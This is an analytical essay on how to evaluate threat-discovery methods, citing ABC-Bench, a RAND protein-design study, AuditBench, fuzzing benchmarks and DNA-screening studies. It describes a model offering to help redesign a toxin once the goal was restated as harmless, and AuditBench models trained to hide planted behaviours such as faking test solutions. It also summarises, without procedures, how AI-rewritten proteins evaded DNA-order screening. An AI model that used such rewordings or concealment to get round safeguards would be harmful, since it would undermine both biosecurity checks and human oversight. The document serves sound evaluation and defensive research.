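Nobody appears to have published a value of r for threat-discovery methods. The nearest evidence comes from tests of AI models on benign and hazardous tasks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models three tasks that are steps towards assembling a viral DNA sequence. The first is to design short pieces of DNA that a laboratory can order and join, and the second is to write code for a robot that mixes the liquids. Both are routine in molecular biology. The third is to get a DNA order past the checks that synthesis companies use to catch dangerous sequences, and the researchers withheld its prompt.

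Each model tried each task ten times, with partial credit and a maximum score of 1. Only four models answered the evasion task often enough to receive a score.

| Model | Designing pieces | Programming the robot | Evading the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

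Of the six possible pairs of the four models, the design task puts three in the same order as the evasion task, which is no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on design and last on evasion. The robot task matches the evasion order on five of the six pairs, but this is weak evidence too. Four of the 24 possible orders of the models match on at least five pairs, so a random order would do as well one time in six. The standard errors for the three lowest robot scores are also all above 0.10, which is enough to change the order.

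Liu and colleagues did not design the two benign tasks as stand-ins for the evasion task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, a summary by the organisation that built the test, calls all three "informative proxy steps" on the way to a biological attack. Liu and colleagues' explanation of the scores is still useful for building a proxy. Published instructions exist for designing the pieces and for programming the robot, but not for the evasion task, where a model has to invent an approach. A threat-discovery method is valuable for finding pathways that nobody has written down, so a proxy made of well-documented procedures would not test the most important ability.

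Refusals removed the other four models from the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the evasion task, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%, although the researchers had worded the prompt to hide its purpose. A threat-discovery method built on one of these models could rank first in a test on cheese but produce no findings on pathogens. Developers can also remove hazardous material from a model's training data or train the model to unlearn it, which would have a similar effect. Unless a custodian can get versions of the models without these restrictions, testing in a benign domain will overrate methods that rely on language models relative to panels of human experts.

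Experts may also misjudge which tasks are equally hard for an AI model. Liu and colleagues paid biologists who could program in Python to attempt the tasks without AI. They averaged 0.20 on the robot task and 0.22 on the evasion task, so a biologist might call the two equally difficult. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 1.00 and 0.78, and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.73 and 0.44. The test's coding format explains some of the difference. SecureBio reports that the models' advantage over the experts was most consistent in coding, and a biologist would normally design DNA pieces with a dedicated program or by hand. A proxy task can easily reward skills, such as coding, that the test requires but that have little to do with the hazard.

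The amount of help a model receives can also change its score. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a real robot, and all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, a higher success rate than in simulation. In the laboratory, an assistant passed each error message back to the model until the code ran, whereas in simulation the model did not always check its own work. A team comparing threat-discovery methods should therefore give them the same feedback in the proxy as they would get in the real domain.

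### The same task on a harmless and a sensitive protein

A RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), came closer to a matched pair. It had seven AI models operate ESM3, a program that designs proteins. One task used green fluorescent protein, which is harmless, and the other used a surface protein of the influenza virus. In both tasks, the model had to produce a version whose sequence was less than 90% identical to the original while keeping the parts essential to its function. The researchers scored whether the model had used the program and the data correctly, but did not assess whether the resulting proteins would work.

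They also wrote several versions of the instructions, from a bare description to one with a good deal of biological detail, and gave each model ten attempts with each version. The most detailed versions helped with the harmless protein, where stating the new protein's length removed a common mistake. With the influenza protein, the models did noticeably worse as the instructions became more detailed. Anyone who had chosen the instructions by testing them on the harmless protein would have chosen the wrong ones for influenza.

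The reversal probably had little to do with the danger of the influenza protein. The influenza data were spread over two databases, while the data for the harmless protein were in one. The most common error on influenza was using only one of the databases, and the researchers suspect that the extra detail led the models to the wrong one. The ESM3 software also came with a tutorial on redesigning the harmless protein. A harmless protein with scattered data and no tutorial might have been a better proxy.

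The result is tentative because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two of the strongest models, refused the influenza task or were blocked by a content filter. The tasks were also too easy to separate the best models. Lee and colleagues saw no clear difference between models whose developers keep them private and those that anyone can download, but they warn that a harder test might have revealed one.

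The same study suggests that making a question harmless by removing its context may also make it easier. Seven models answered 32 general questions about which biological program suits a given job, and 29 questions set in a specific scenario, usually with some risk attached. Six of the seven scored above 80% on the multiple-choice version of the general questions. All seven did worse on the scenarios, and the drop was noticeable even among models that answered nearly every question. The two sets contained different questions, so the scenarios may have been harder for other reasons. But a threat-discovery method has to work out what matters in a particular situation, and a proxy without context would not test this.

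### Using a proxy to judge how serious a threat is

Researchers sometimes use a proxy to decide whether a threat is real. This requires more than rank agreement between the proxy and the hazardous domain. One team used computer simulations to show that AI design software could rewrite harmful proteins so that the programs that screen DNA orders might miss them. The team did not make the rewritten proteins, so nobody knew whether they would work. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) later rewrote safe proteins instead and tested them in the laboratory.

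The software could produce new versions whose predicted shapes resembled the originals, but these versions did not necessarily stay active. The researchers concluded that the software could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and evaded screening. In the preprint, they limited this conclusion to design models commonly used in early 2024, when the work began.

Ikonomova and colleagues were testing protein-design software, but their experiment also tested the weakest step of a pathway from the earlier simulation, which specialists could only call plausible. They did this without making anything dangerous. A custodian comparing threat-discovery methods could test some of the findings on a secret list in the same way, and so reclassify them from plausible to confirmed or false. This would be slow, since the researchers report that testing the designs took significant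 time, skill and resources.

The conclusion that the threat is limited assumes that harmful proteins are at least as hard to rewrite as the safe ones. If the safe proteins are unusually fragile, the software could fail on them and still succeed on a toxin. Rank agreement would not reveal this, because the best design program could still come first on both kinds of protein. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite the laboratory result as additional reassurance in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, but they word the conclusion cautiously and expect design software to improve.

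General biology tests are even harder to interpret in this way. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight AI developers had published about biological risk. They argue that a low score is reassuring but a high score is ambiguous, because the tests leave out much of what makes the real task difficult. One test, for example, asks a model to find errors the test's designers inserted into published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could just look up the correct instructions. Ho and Berg think more highly of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on its questions in their own specialities.

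Ho and Berg, who write for the research organisation Epoch AI, also say that hands-on laboratory trials can exaggerate the help that AI gives if the task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. The trials can also understate that help, because a determined attacker may work for much longer than the trial lasts.

Much of this criticism matters less for ranking methods, because the order stays the same if free equipment raises every method's score by a similar amount. Saturation is a more serious problem, because a test cannot rank methods that all get full marks. By June 2025, AI models were close to the maximum on most of the public biology tests that Ho and Berg examined. The same had begun to happen with ABC-Bench's robot task, where two models got the maximum score of 1.00. A proxy for threat-discovery methods should therefore contain pathways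 that even the best current method misses.

### Whether a useful proxy is itself dangerous

The main objection to benign proxies is that one similar enough to the hazardous task to be informative may also help an attacker. In the RAND study, the two tasks used the same software and nearly the same steps, so a detailed guide to redesigning the harmless protein would also explain most of how to redesign the harmful one. Lee and colleagues did not publish their exact prompts. During development, one model refused to help redesign a toxin but offered to help if the user restated the goal as a harmless one, a change that may make very little difference to the assistance given.

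ABC-Bench raises the same difficulty. Its DNA design task is ordinary laboratory work, but Liu and colleagues note that the technique also has malicious uses, and they suggest restricting the most capable versions of this skill to some users. Three of the Claude models refused the task in more than half of their attempts. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that publishing such tests creates an attention hazard, but they judge the benefits to be greater.

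One reply is that a proxy can share the hazardous domain's reasoning without sharing its subject matter. The cheese example involves planning, tacit knowledge, troubleshooting and evasion, but nothing about pathogens. In Bostrom's terms, this removes the data hazard, because the findings contain no sequence or recipe, but it does not fully remove the idea hazard. For example, a method might find that a cheese forger can avoid inspection by learning when the inspector takes samples, and the same idea applies to any inspector. Specialists in the hazardous domain should therefore read the proxy findings before publication and hold back any that transfer too well. If they hold back more than a few, the comparison loses the openness that justified using a proxy.

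The objection is weaker when the danger lies in a particular object, such as a software flaw, rather than in a general technique. A flaw in the imaginary theatre's booking software is useless elsewhere, even if finding it took the same skill as finding one in a hospital's software. The team can therefore make the theatre very realistic at little risk, unless the flaw is a common mistake that hospitals also make. In biology, the danger more often lies in the general technique, and working on a realistic proxy teaches some of it.

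Researchers can also combine several proxies that are each too unlike the hazardous domain to be dangerous. Suppose scores on four proxies each correlate at 0.5 with scores in the real domain and at 0.3 with one another. Comparing two methods on one proxy identifies the better method 67% of the time. The average score over all four correlates at 0.73 with the real domain and identifies the better method 76% of the time. If the proxies instead correlate at 0.8 with one another, the average identifies the better method only 68% of the time. The team should choose proxies that test different skills, such as one built around planning and another around evading a check.

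A custodian could hold the closest proxies under managed access and release them only to vetted applicants. Testing on a restricted proxy with a correlation of 0.8 would identify the better method 80% of the time. Testing on the four distant proxies together would do so almost as often, and anyone could rerun those tests.

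## Testing methods on threats that the examiner already knows

Researchers can also run methods on a system whose threats the examiner already knows. A method's recall is the share of these threats that it finds, so a method that finds 12 out of 20 has a recall of 60%. To publish the list of threats safely, the examiner can plant threats in a test system. She can also use real threats that someone has since disclosed or fixed, and give each method only what people knew before the disclosure or fix.

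In the library, the examiner could alter a copy of the assistant so that it cancels a fine whenever a member mentions a bereavement, and renews books that someone else has reserved. She gives the copy to each team without saying what she changed. Afterwards she can publish the changes, the teams' reports and her marking, because the flaws exist only in the copy. She also doesn't need specialists to judge whether these threats are real, because she has a list of the changes she made. She still has to decide whether a vague finding matches a planted flaw, and she can't publish a planted flaw that would also work against a real hospital.

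### Planted behaviours in language models

In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *AuditBench*. They compared auditing tools, which help an investigator find out how a model tends to behave. They did not compare methods for finding harm pathways, but their design could be used for that too.

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations that showed it or invented documents that described it. They also trained every model, either weakly or strongly, not to admit to its behaviour. This gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

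The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, or a little under 20,000 words, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model counted the run as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers tested 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a tool. They ran each configuration 16 times on each model, for 896 runs per configuration and 11,648 in total.

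| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and the best tool, scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a chat message. "Scaffolded" means a second language model writes a varied batch of inputs and the agent receives all the results. Without scaffolding, text completion and two similar tools did no better than chat alone.

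The success rate measures recall but not false alarms, because nine wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score. In a comparison of threat-discovery methods, specialists would have to check those nine guesses too.

The ranking depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On models trained with documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs with the weaker concealment and 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of about 31% on models trained with conversations. On models trained with conversations and the stronger concealment, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

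Tools that read or alter a model's internal calculations helped on some models and hurt on others. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones. An examiner who had built only one type of model could have concluded that the tools help or that they hurt, depending on the type. Part of this pattern may come from tuning, since the researchers developed their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker concealment, and included those models in the results.

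The choice of behaviours mattered too. Petri's summaries helped the agent identify a model that gives in to users who are wrong. It succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 with chat alone. For a model that withholds information to protect animals, the agent succeeded in 37 runs with the summaries and 60 with chat alone. If the key had contained only these two behaviours, the two configurations would have nearly tied, with 78 and 77 successes.

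Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by giving a fixed set of each tool's outputs directly to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asking for ten guesses. Some tools that did well in this test failed to improve the agent's results. One reason was that the agent didn't use them. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from the summaries.

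Agents also misread good evidence. One planted behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. A tool that reads the model's internal calculations pointed to programming competitions, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Analysts could likewise miss a threat even when a threat-discovery method gives them useful clues. The examiner should therefore score the analysts' final list of threats, not just the material that the method gives them.

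### What software testers learned from planted bugs

Software researchers began planting bugs partly because counting real ones had proved unreliable. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers on fuzzing, or testing with generated inputs, and found problems in every evaluation. Many papers counted the inputs that made a program crash, after using a rule to remove duplicates. When Klees and colleagues did this for one program, they counted 57,142 supposedly unique crashes, but nine repairs to the program fixed them all.

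Klees and colleagues also compared two fuzzers, AFL and a modified version, AFLFast, and found that which one performed better depended on the set-up. On one program, a single run of AFL produced about 1,200 crashes and a single run of AFLFast about 800. But over 30 runs, the median was 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. With different starting files, AFL was ahead after six hours and behind after 24. They recommended repeated runs, longer tests and programs with known bugs. *SoK* (2024), a later review of 150 fuzzing papers, found that researchers still widely disregarded such advice on statistics and systematic errors.

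LAVA, a tool introduced in 2016, automatically inserts known bugs into existing programs. In the simplest version, a program crashes when part of its input equals a particular number. This makes the bugs easy to count but leaves a pattern that fuzzers can exploit. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers on programs with planted bugs, most of them inserted by LAVA. In one set of runs, the fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs. When the researchers gave it a list of the constants in each program's code, it found 655. That gain would carry over only to real bugs that depend on similar constants.

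Three of the programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported real bugs, and no fuzzer found any of them. This result exaggerates how much harder the real bugs were to find than the planted ones, because most of the real bugs needed an error detector that the researchers had left off, and 17 needed the program to start with different options. Improved fuzzers later found three of the real bugs in one program. The bugs' locations are better evidence that the real bugs were harder to find. In those three programs, 172 of 204 planted bugs lay at most one step from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. To reach two of the real bugs, a fuzzer would have had to get through at least two functions outside that easily reached code.

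Bundt and colleagues showed that fuzzers found planted bugs more easily than real ones. Whether the two kinds of bug would rank the fuzzers in the same order is still unknown, because every fuzzer scored zero on the real bugs. The researchers still recommend planted bugs because they are easy to produce in large numbers, but want them to be better hidden and more like real ones.

Magma, another collection of test programs, uses real bugs that developers have already fixed. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team put 118 of these bugs back into current versions of seven programs. Beside each bug they added a small check that records whether the fuzzer reached the faulty code and whether it triggered the fault. In a 2025 test of a larger version of Magma with 127 bugs, three fuzzers together reached 77 but triggered only 43. An examiner could score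 threat-discovery methods in a similar way. For example, a method would reach the flaw in the library assistant by reporting that its identity checks are weak, but would trigger it only by explaining how a stranger gets the record.

An answer key like this goes out of date. When the team came to update Magma, 57 of its 138 bugs no longer fitted the programs' current code. They repaired most of these and dropped 11. Like a public proxy, a published key also becomes less useful as developers tune their tools to it. Klees and colleagues suggested combining a fixed set of test programs with a set that changes often. An examiner comparing threat-discovery methods could similarly use new keys and keep each one secret until the test is over.

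### A competition with planted and real flaws

DARPA, the American defence research agency, combined planted and real flaws in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help, over about 143 hours. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 63 planted flaws in 48 scored projects. Eight of the projects had no planted flaws, so any flaw a system found there would be real. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the systems' language models could not have seen them in training.

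DARPA reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. Their combined recall was 86% if 63 flaws were planted, but DARPA said in a podcast that there were 70, which would lower the recall to 77%. The counts of real flaws also differ, with 18 in DARPA's account and 25 in the later study. Someone comparing methods should publish the key as well as the totals, so that readers can resolve such differences.

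Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability. Trail of Bits and the third-placed team, Theori, stopped making progress partway through, probably after a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Theori would have come second without a penalty for inaccurate submissions. Zhang and colleagues found in their own tests that ordinary fuzzing could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and they concluded that a system that reliably applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

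Crashes and full disks matter to a team choosing a tool for immediate use, but a researcher who wants to know which approach finds more flaws has to separate these failures from the approach itself. Zhang and colleagues could not fully do this because the organisers had designed their records for live monitoring and scoring. An examiner comparing threat-discovery methods should record why each run ended, so that readers don't mistake a software failure for a weak method.

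### Testing on incidents that have since come to light

A similar test could use AI incidents that developers or news outlets reported in 2026. The examiner would first set a rule for choosing them, such as including every incident in a public database between January and June that caused a financial loss. Otherwise she might pick incidents that favor one method.

Suppose that in March a travel company's AI agent began cancelling and rebooking customers' flights without asking, because the company had told it to keep fares down. The examiner collects what was public at the end of February, such as the company's description of the agent, what the agent could do, and earlier incidents with similar agents. Each method receives this file and returns its 20 most important pathways. Judges who don't know which method wrote which list then look for the flight cancellations. The limit of 20 stops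 a method from winning by listing everything. The judges can't count the other pathways as false just because they haven't happened yet.

A language model can spoil this test by naming the pathway from memory. If it was trained in June, its training data may include reports of the cancelled flights. Removing the company's name may not help, because the model could still identify the case from the rest of the file. The examiner should block web searches during the test. DARPA's competition had a similar rule. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper about one of the competing systems, describes rounds with no internet access except to approved language models and the resources needed to build the system.

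The safest choice is a model whose training data ends before the first incident. To test which of the competition's flaws a standard technique could repair, Zhang and colleagues used a model whose data ended in October 2024, before the organisers issued the final challenges. But an older model may make a method look worse than it would with a current one.

The examiner can check a newer model for leaks by comparing it with an older one. Suppose she runs the same method with both models on 40 incidents. The older model's training data ends before any of them occurred, and the newer model's ends after the first 20.

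| Incidents identified | First 20 | Last 20 |
|---|---|---|
| With the older model | 6 | 5 |
| With the newer model | 14 | 7 |

The newer model gains eight on the incidents it may have read about and only two on the others. If the two groups are about equally hard, most of the eight probably come from memory, and the examiner should use only the last 20 incidents. Twenty are too few to distinguish methods that perform similarly, and she will need new incidents for the next model.

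Human experts also read the news, and the examiner can't choose experts whose knowledge ends at a chosen date. She could instead collect every method's findings now and score them against next year's incidents. This removes the leak for both people and models, but she would have to keep any hazardous findings secret in the meantime.

In cyber offence, repaired flaws provide a steady supply of test cases. Biology offers far fewer, because the most serious pathways have not led to an attack and many of the weaknesses behind them can't be repaired. A test on past incidents therefore mostly measures how well methods find the kinds of harm that have already happened and been reported.

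### Recall rewards finding what the examiner imagined

An examiner can plant only threats she has thought of. Suppose she plants ten flaws in the library assistant that all let an impostor see a member's record. Unknown to her, the assistant also has 30 real flaws of other kinds.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found, out of 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Real flaws found, out of 30 | 3 | 12 |
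| Recall on the answer key | 90% | 60% |
| Share of all 40 flaws found | 30% | 45% |

Method A wins on recall because it searches where the examiner expected flaws to be. Using real bugs for the key doesn't fully solve this, because someone still has to choose them from the bugs that have already been found. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) gives an example from fuzzing. If the chosen bugs lie in the part of a program that reads its input, the ranking will favour fuzzers that test this part over those that get deeper into the program.

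Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, makes a broader version of this argument. Standard safety tests measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a list of harms that the designers fixed in advance. Automated red-teaming often beats human red-teaming on these tests, but this doesn't justify the conclusion some people draw, that human testers are becoming unnecessary. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the people a test is written for and the people who end up using the system, and argues that automated methods can't close this gap by searching the same list more thoroughly.

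The note compares this to pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people. In a 2020 study, the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. More tests on light-skinned people would not have revealed the error.

Gaikwad also ran a small experiment, putting 75 harmful requests from a standard test to Llama 3.1 8B, first in English and then in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. A classifier flagged none of the English answers as unsafe, but 35 of the 375 answers in the other languages. The statistical test gives a probability of about one in 770 that such a difference would arise by chance, but it treats the 375 translated requests as independent when they are the same 75 requests in five languages. No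 native speaker checked the answers.

The experiment supports the claim that an English test misses failures elsewhere, but it provides little evidence about whether automation could find them. Every harm in it was already on the standard list, and software did the translating and marking once a person had chosen the languages. Gaikwad says it would count against the argument if an automated attacker that started from an English-centred list found harms specific to other regions as often as evaluators from those regions do. The note does not report such a test. Many threat-discovery methods don't start from a fixed list and may well find harms that the examiner never considered, but a recall score doesn't count those harms.

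Examiners could score unplanned valid findings separately. Gaikwad proposes something similar, with one score for searching a stated list and another for how quickly a method finds new categories of harm. In the library example, readers would see that A found three unplanned flaws and B found 12, and could decide how much to value originality. DARPA's competition shows that this can work, since every team found at least one real flaw. However, *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, reports that real flaws also counted towards the competition score, and the combined total doesn't show how original each system was.

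Unplanned findings take much more work to check than planted ones. In software, an input that crashes the program is strong evidence of a flaw, but a language model's suspected behaviours can be hard to reproduce. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. They could reliably reproduce only one, in which a model wrote the user's next message as well as its own. It came from a mistake in their training data, so they corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The other suspected behaviours appeared in fewer than 1% of about 17,000 further attempts.

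The separate score also has no known total to compare it with. An examiner can reliably estimate the total from the planted flaws, as capture-recapture does with marked fish, only if the method finds planted and real flaws equally easily. The fuzzing results suggest that methods often don't. Method B found 60% of the planted flaws and 12 real ones, which gives an estimate of 20 real flaws in total. Method A's figures give an estimate of about three, when the true number is 30.

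A better key can reduce the problem. For example, several examiners with different backgrounds could plant flaws independently, or each method's developers could plant some for the rival method. The examiner would still need the separate score for threats that none of them had imagined. In a hazardous field, findings of this kind are real and may be unfixed, so she could publish the planted flaws and every method's recall in full, but might have to publish only a number for the most original findings.

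## Publishing results with the findings redacted, grouped or withheld

A custodian who publishes only a number for the most dangerous findings still has to decide what else to release about the comparison, such as which AI system the methods examined, who ran them and how the judges scored them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum proposed three tiers for sorting this kind of information from tests of AI models' biological capabilities. The tiers can also be applied to a comparison of threat-discovery methods.

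| Who sees it | What the Forum puts there | In a comparison of methods |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Research question, field, general method, participants' expertise, main results, limitations | The kinds of method, the analysts' expertise, the number of valid findings from each method |
| Trusted networks | Fully specified threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation | The harm pathways, the full procedures, the judges' reasons |
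| Only those who need it to manage the risk | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private datasets | Findings that work on a particular AI model, with the evidence |

Trusted networks include government agencies, other AI developers and selected researchers. If a threat could do very great harm, the Forum would mostly withhold the full description even from them. Members of these networks may therefore never see the findings that decide a comparison between methods.

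The public tier would help readers assess whether the comparison was fair, because it covers the analysts' expertise, the general procedure and the limitations. It would help them less in checking the judges' decisions. The Forum wants public reports to explain how researchers calculated their results, but it would move any detail that reveals a dangerous capability to the second tier. A custodian could publish a rule that two findings count as the same if they rely on the same missing safeguard, but not the borderline pairs that the judges argued over. Without those pairs, readers cannot tell whether the judges applied the rule consistently.

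### When the result decides what readers see

The Forum says that whether to publish eight of the 18 items on its list depends on the results. For example, researchers would normally name the AI model they tested, but might not if they had found a weakness that could significantly increase the risk of a biological attack. They would also normally summarise their main findings, but might leave out one that confirmed a new threat. Some experts want more openness than usual when a developer reports that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to examine that claim and the details are less likely to help anyone do harm.

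These rules make sense for a single test, but over many tests they fill the public record with tests that found little. Suppose researchers try each of two methods on 20 AI systems and count a trial as a success if the method finds a serious new threat.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials, out of 20 | 10 (50%) | 5 (25%) |
| Successful trials withheld | 9 | 2 |
| Trials published | 11 | 18 |
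| Successes among published trials | 1 of 11 (9%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

Method A succeeds twice as often as method B, but the published trials alone make B look better. Custodians withheld more of A's successes because its findings were more dangerous. The usual publication bias has the opposite effect, since researchers and journals tend to favour positive results.

Custodians could correct the record by publishing the number of trials they withheld for each method. A reader who knew that all nine of A's missing trials were successes could add them back and get 10 out of 20. But if custodians withhold only successes, an attacker who sees "withheld" beside the name of an AI model can infer that someone has found a serious threat involving it.

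A custodian can avoid this by deciding how much to publish before she sees the results. She might promise to release only each method's total over all 20 trials, whatever it turns out to be. Readers would then lose the details of the unsuccessful trials, most of which would have been safe to publish.

Researchers can come under pressure to withhold a test's results because the test found a threat. In October 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist at the company, found that AI software could rewrite the toxin ricin in ways that DNA-order screening programs missed. When they brought a paper about it to a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them they probably didn't want to distribute it, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They and their collaborators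 posted a preprint 14 months later, after the programs' makers had updated them. If the programs had caught every rewritten version, the official would have had little reason to object.

### Redaction and the STREAM standard

The Forum's tiers specify where information should go, but not how much of it a report needs to be adequate. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. For each criterion, a report earns one point, half a point or nothing. The criteria cover only the quality of the reporting, so a thorough report of a bad test can still get full marks.

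McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to handle sensitive detail in two ways, the first of which is redaction. They ask for at least one sample question and answer from each test, but developers may black out most of it as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. In their example, they remove the pathogen and the laboratory steps but keep the form of the question and the approximate length of the missing passages. They also state that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty, so readers know it is typical.

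The second is attestation, in which a developer gives a sensitive detail to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report instead. The developer loses no marks for leaving the detail out, but readers have to trust the body's judgement about something they can't see.

Redaction is hard because the remaining words limit what the missing ones could be. Suppose the custodian of the library findings publishes this: "A stranger writes to the assistant as a member's [redacted]. The assistant looks up the member and sends the stranger her [redacted]." Most readers would easily guess "relative" and "borrowing history". Guessing the missing words in a biology finding might take a specialist. Before publishing a redacted finding, the custodian could ask a specialist who hasn't seen the original to fill in the gaps. If the specialist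 succeeds, the custodian should remove more.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote their criteria for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but many of the criteria would also suit a comparison of threat-discovery methods.

| What the STREAM criteria cover | The equivalent for a comparison of methods |
|---|---|
| The type of attacker, the means of attack and the AI capability of concern | The scope that both methods received |
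| The scores that would count as evidence of danger or safety, and whether the researchers set them in advance | The lead that one method needs in order to count as better, set in advance |
| A sample question and answer, and how typical they are | A redacted finding from each method, and how typical it is |
| Who graded the answers, how, and how far they agreed | Who judged and matched the findings, how, and how far they agreed |
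| The exact model version, its active safeguards and the prompting techniques | The same details for every language model that a method uses |
| The number of runs and the uncertainty in the scores | The number of runs and analysts per method, and the uncertainty |
| Human performance on the same test, or another point of comparison | The result of simply asking a language model for a list of threats |
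| Notable disagreements about what the results mean | The number of findings on which the judges could not agree |

A custodian could publish almost all of this without describing a harm pathway. The main exceptions are the sample findings and, for some methods, the prompts. The scope can also be general enough to publish. One of McCaslin and colleagues' sample texts describes the attackers as a small group of novices with about $15,000, which helps a reader interpret a test without helping anyone carry out an attack.

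A few criteria don't apply here, such as the one on how long the developer had to study the results before releasing the model. McCaslin and colleagues assess one document at a time, so a developer could get full marks for reporting a favourable comparison while hiding unfavourable ones.

### A comparison of DNA-screening software

The project that began with ricin is the most complete working example of a restricted comparison. It compared programs that screen DNA orders, not threat-discovery methods, but the researchers still had to decide what to publish about dangerous test material and the programs' failures.

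Most screening programs look for similarity to known dangerous sequences. They are less able to recognise a rewritten protein because its sequence is very different from the original's, even though it should fold into much the same shape.

Horvitz and Wittmann first tested thousands of rewritten versions of ricin at two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and the suppliers' screening missed them. They then formed a larger team with the suppliers and makers of screening software. Microsoft Research says on its podcast that this team extended the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. The team generated a few hundred to a couple of thousand new versions of each protein, and used other software to predict each version's structure and estimate which versions were most likely to work. They ran the original screening programs on all the versions,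 then repeated the test with updated programs.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025) reports that the original programs could not reliably detect the rewritten proteins and that the updates greatly improved detection. The best-known figure, a mean detection rate of 97% after the updates, comes from their earlier preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

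That figure covers only the versions that the structure predictions marked as more likely to work. It is also an average over the programs, so a reader can't recover the individual results. Four programs that each detect 97% have the same average as three that detect everything and one that detects 88%. A company using the weakest program would be much less safe in the second case.

The predictions were also untested, because the team did not make any of the proteins. In *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, a report carried by the Alabama radio station WBHM, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall calls laboratory work an important reality check but notes that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. The later experiment avoided this problem by using safe proteins.

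### The follow-up on shorter pieces of DNA

In July 2026 Wittmann and colleagues published a second comparison, which tested whether four updated programs could still recognise the rewritten sequences when cut into fragments. The researchers used 5,505 sequences that stood for dangerous proteins and 1,036 for harmless ones. They cut these into about 870,000 fragments of eight different lengths, and counted a sequence as detected if a program flagged at least one of its fragments.

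They scored the programs by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines missed threats and false alarms in one number. Let TP be the number of dangerous sequences that a program flags and FN the number it misses. Let FP be the number of harmless sequences it flags and TN the number it correctly lets through. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

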